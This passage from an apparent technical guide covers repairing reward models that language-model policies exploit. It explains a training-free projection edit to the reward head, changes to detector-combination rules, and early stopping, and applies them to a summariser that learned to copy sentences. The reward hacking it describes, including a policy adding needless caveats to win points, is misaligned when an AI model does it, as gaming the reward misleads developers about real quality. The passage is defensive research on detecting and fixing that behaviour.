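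Their own method edits the detector without any training. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, its last internal state, and computes the score as $w^\top h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each kind of flaw, the researchers took the pairs that fooled the model and averaged the difference between the flawed answer's $h$ and the sound answer's. This gives a direction in which the model is mistakenly generous. With $P$ as the projection onto all such directions, the new weights are

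$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

At $\alpha = 1$, moving an answer along any of those directions no longer changes its score. The researchers chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, which turn the former bonus into a penalty. The edit raised the share of correct preferences on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points. On the other flaws, the share changed by between −2 and +4 points.

The experiment tested the edited models on fixed pairs and didn't train a policy against them, so it doesn't show how soon a policy would find another direction to exploit. The penalty at $\alpha$ above 1 might also be exploitable. For example, a policy might add needless caveats because the edited model now gives lower scores to responses without them. The method also needs a detector whose final step is linear and whose weights the developer can change, which rules out detectors available only through an online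 service.

If several detectors share the blind spot, the developer has to repair enough of them to correct the combined score. Suppose two equally weighted entailment detectors both overrate a copied sentence by 0.3. Fixing one still leaves their average 0.15 too high.

### Changing the rule or stopping earlier

A new combination rule requires no training, but it can only use information that the panel already provides. If the held-out scorer reveals a flaw that one detector in the reward also catches, a minimum or a gate can give that detector more influence on the reward.

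Stopping training earlier takes even less work and keeps any real improvement made before the decline. It is the only repair available to a developer who can't identify the flaw. It doesn't work when exploitation begins almost at once, as it did for the mathematics model that lost most of its accuracy within five steps. It also gives up any improvement that longer training with a better reward could have brought.

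| Repair | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a detector | A flaw that no detector measures | The new detector can no longer serve as an independent check |
| Retrain or edit a detector | A property that the panel measures badly | Needs examples of the flaw, and access to the detector's weights |
| Change the rule | A flaw that at least one detector catches | More false alarms if that detector gains a veto |
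| Stop earlier | A slow decline, or an unknown cause | Leaves the blind spot in place |

The developers should address the summariser's copying first, because neither the civility score nor the entailment score measures whether a summary includes the main finding. They could add a detector that checks for the document's conclusion, and lower the weight on entailment so that the total favours safe omissions less. They should resume from a checkpoint that predates the copying, since the later policy already gives copied sentences a high probability. They also need to measure $m(r)$ again, because the same reward value now means something different. If the detector they add was their held-out scorer, they need a new held-out scorer before training resumes.
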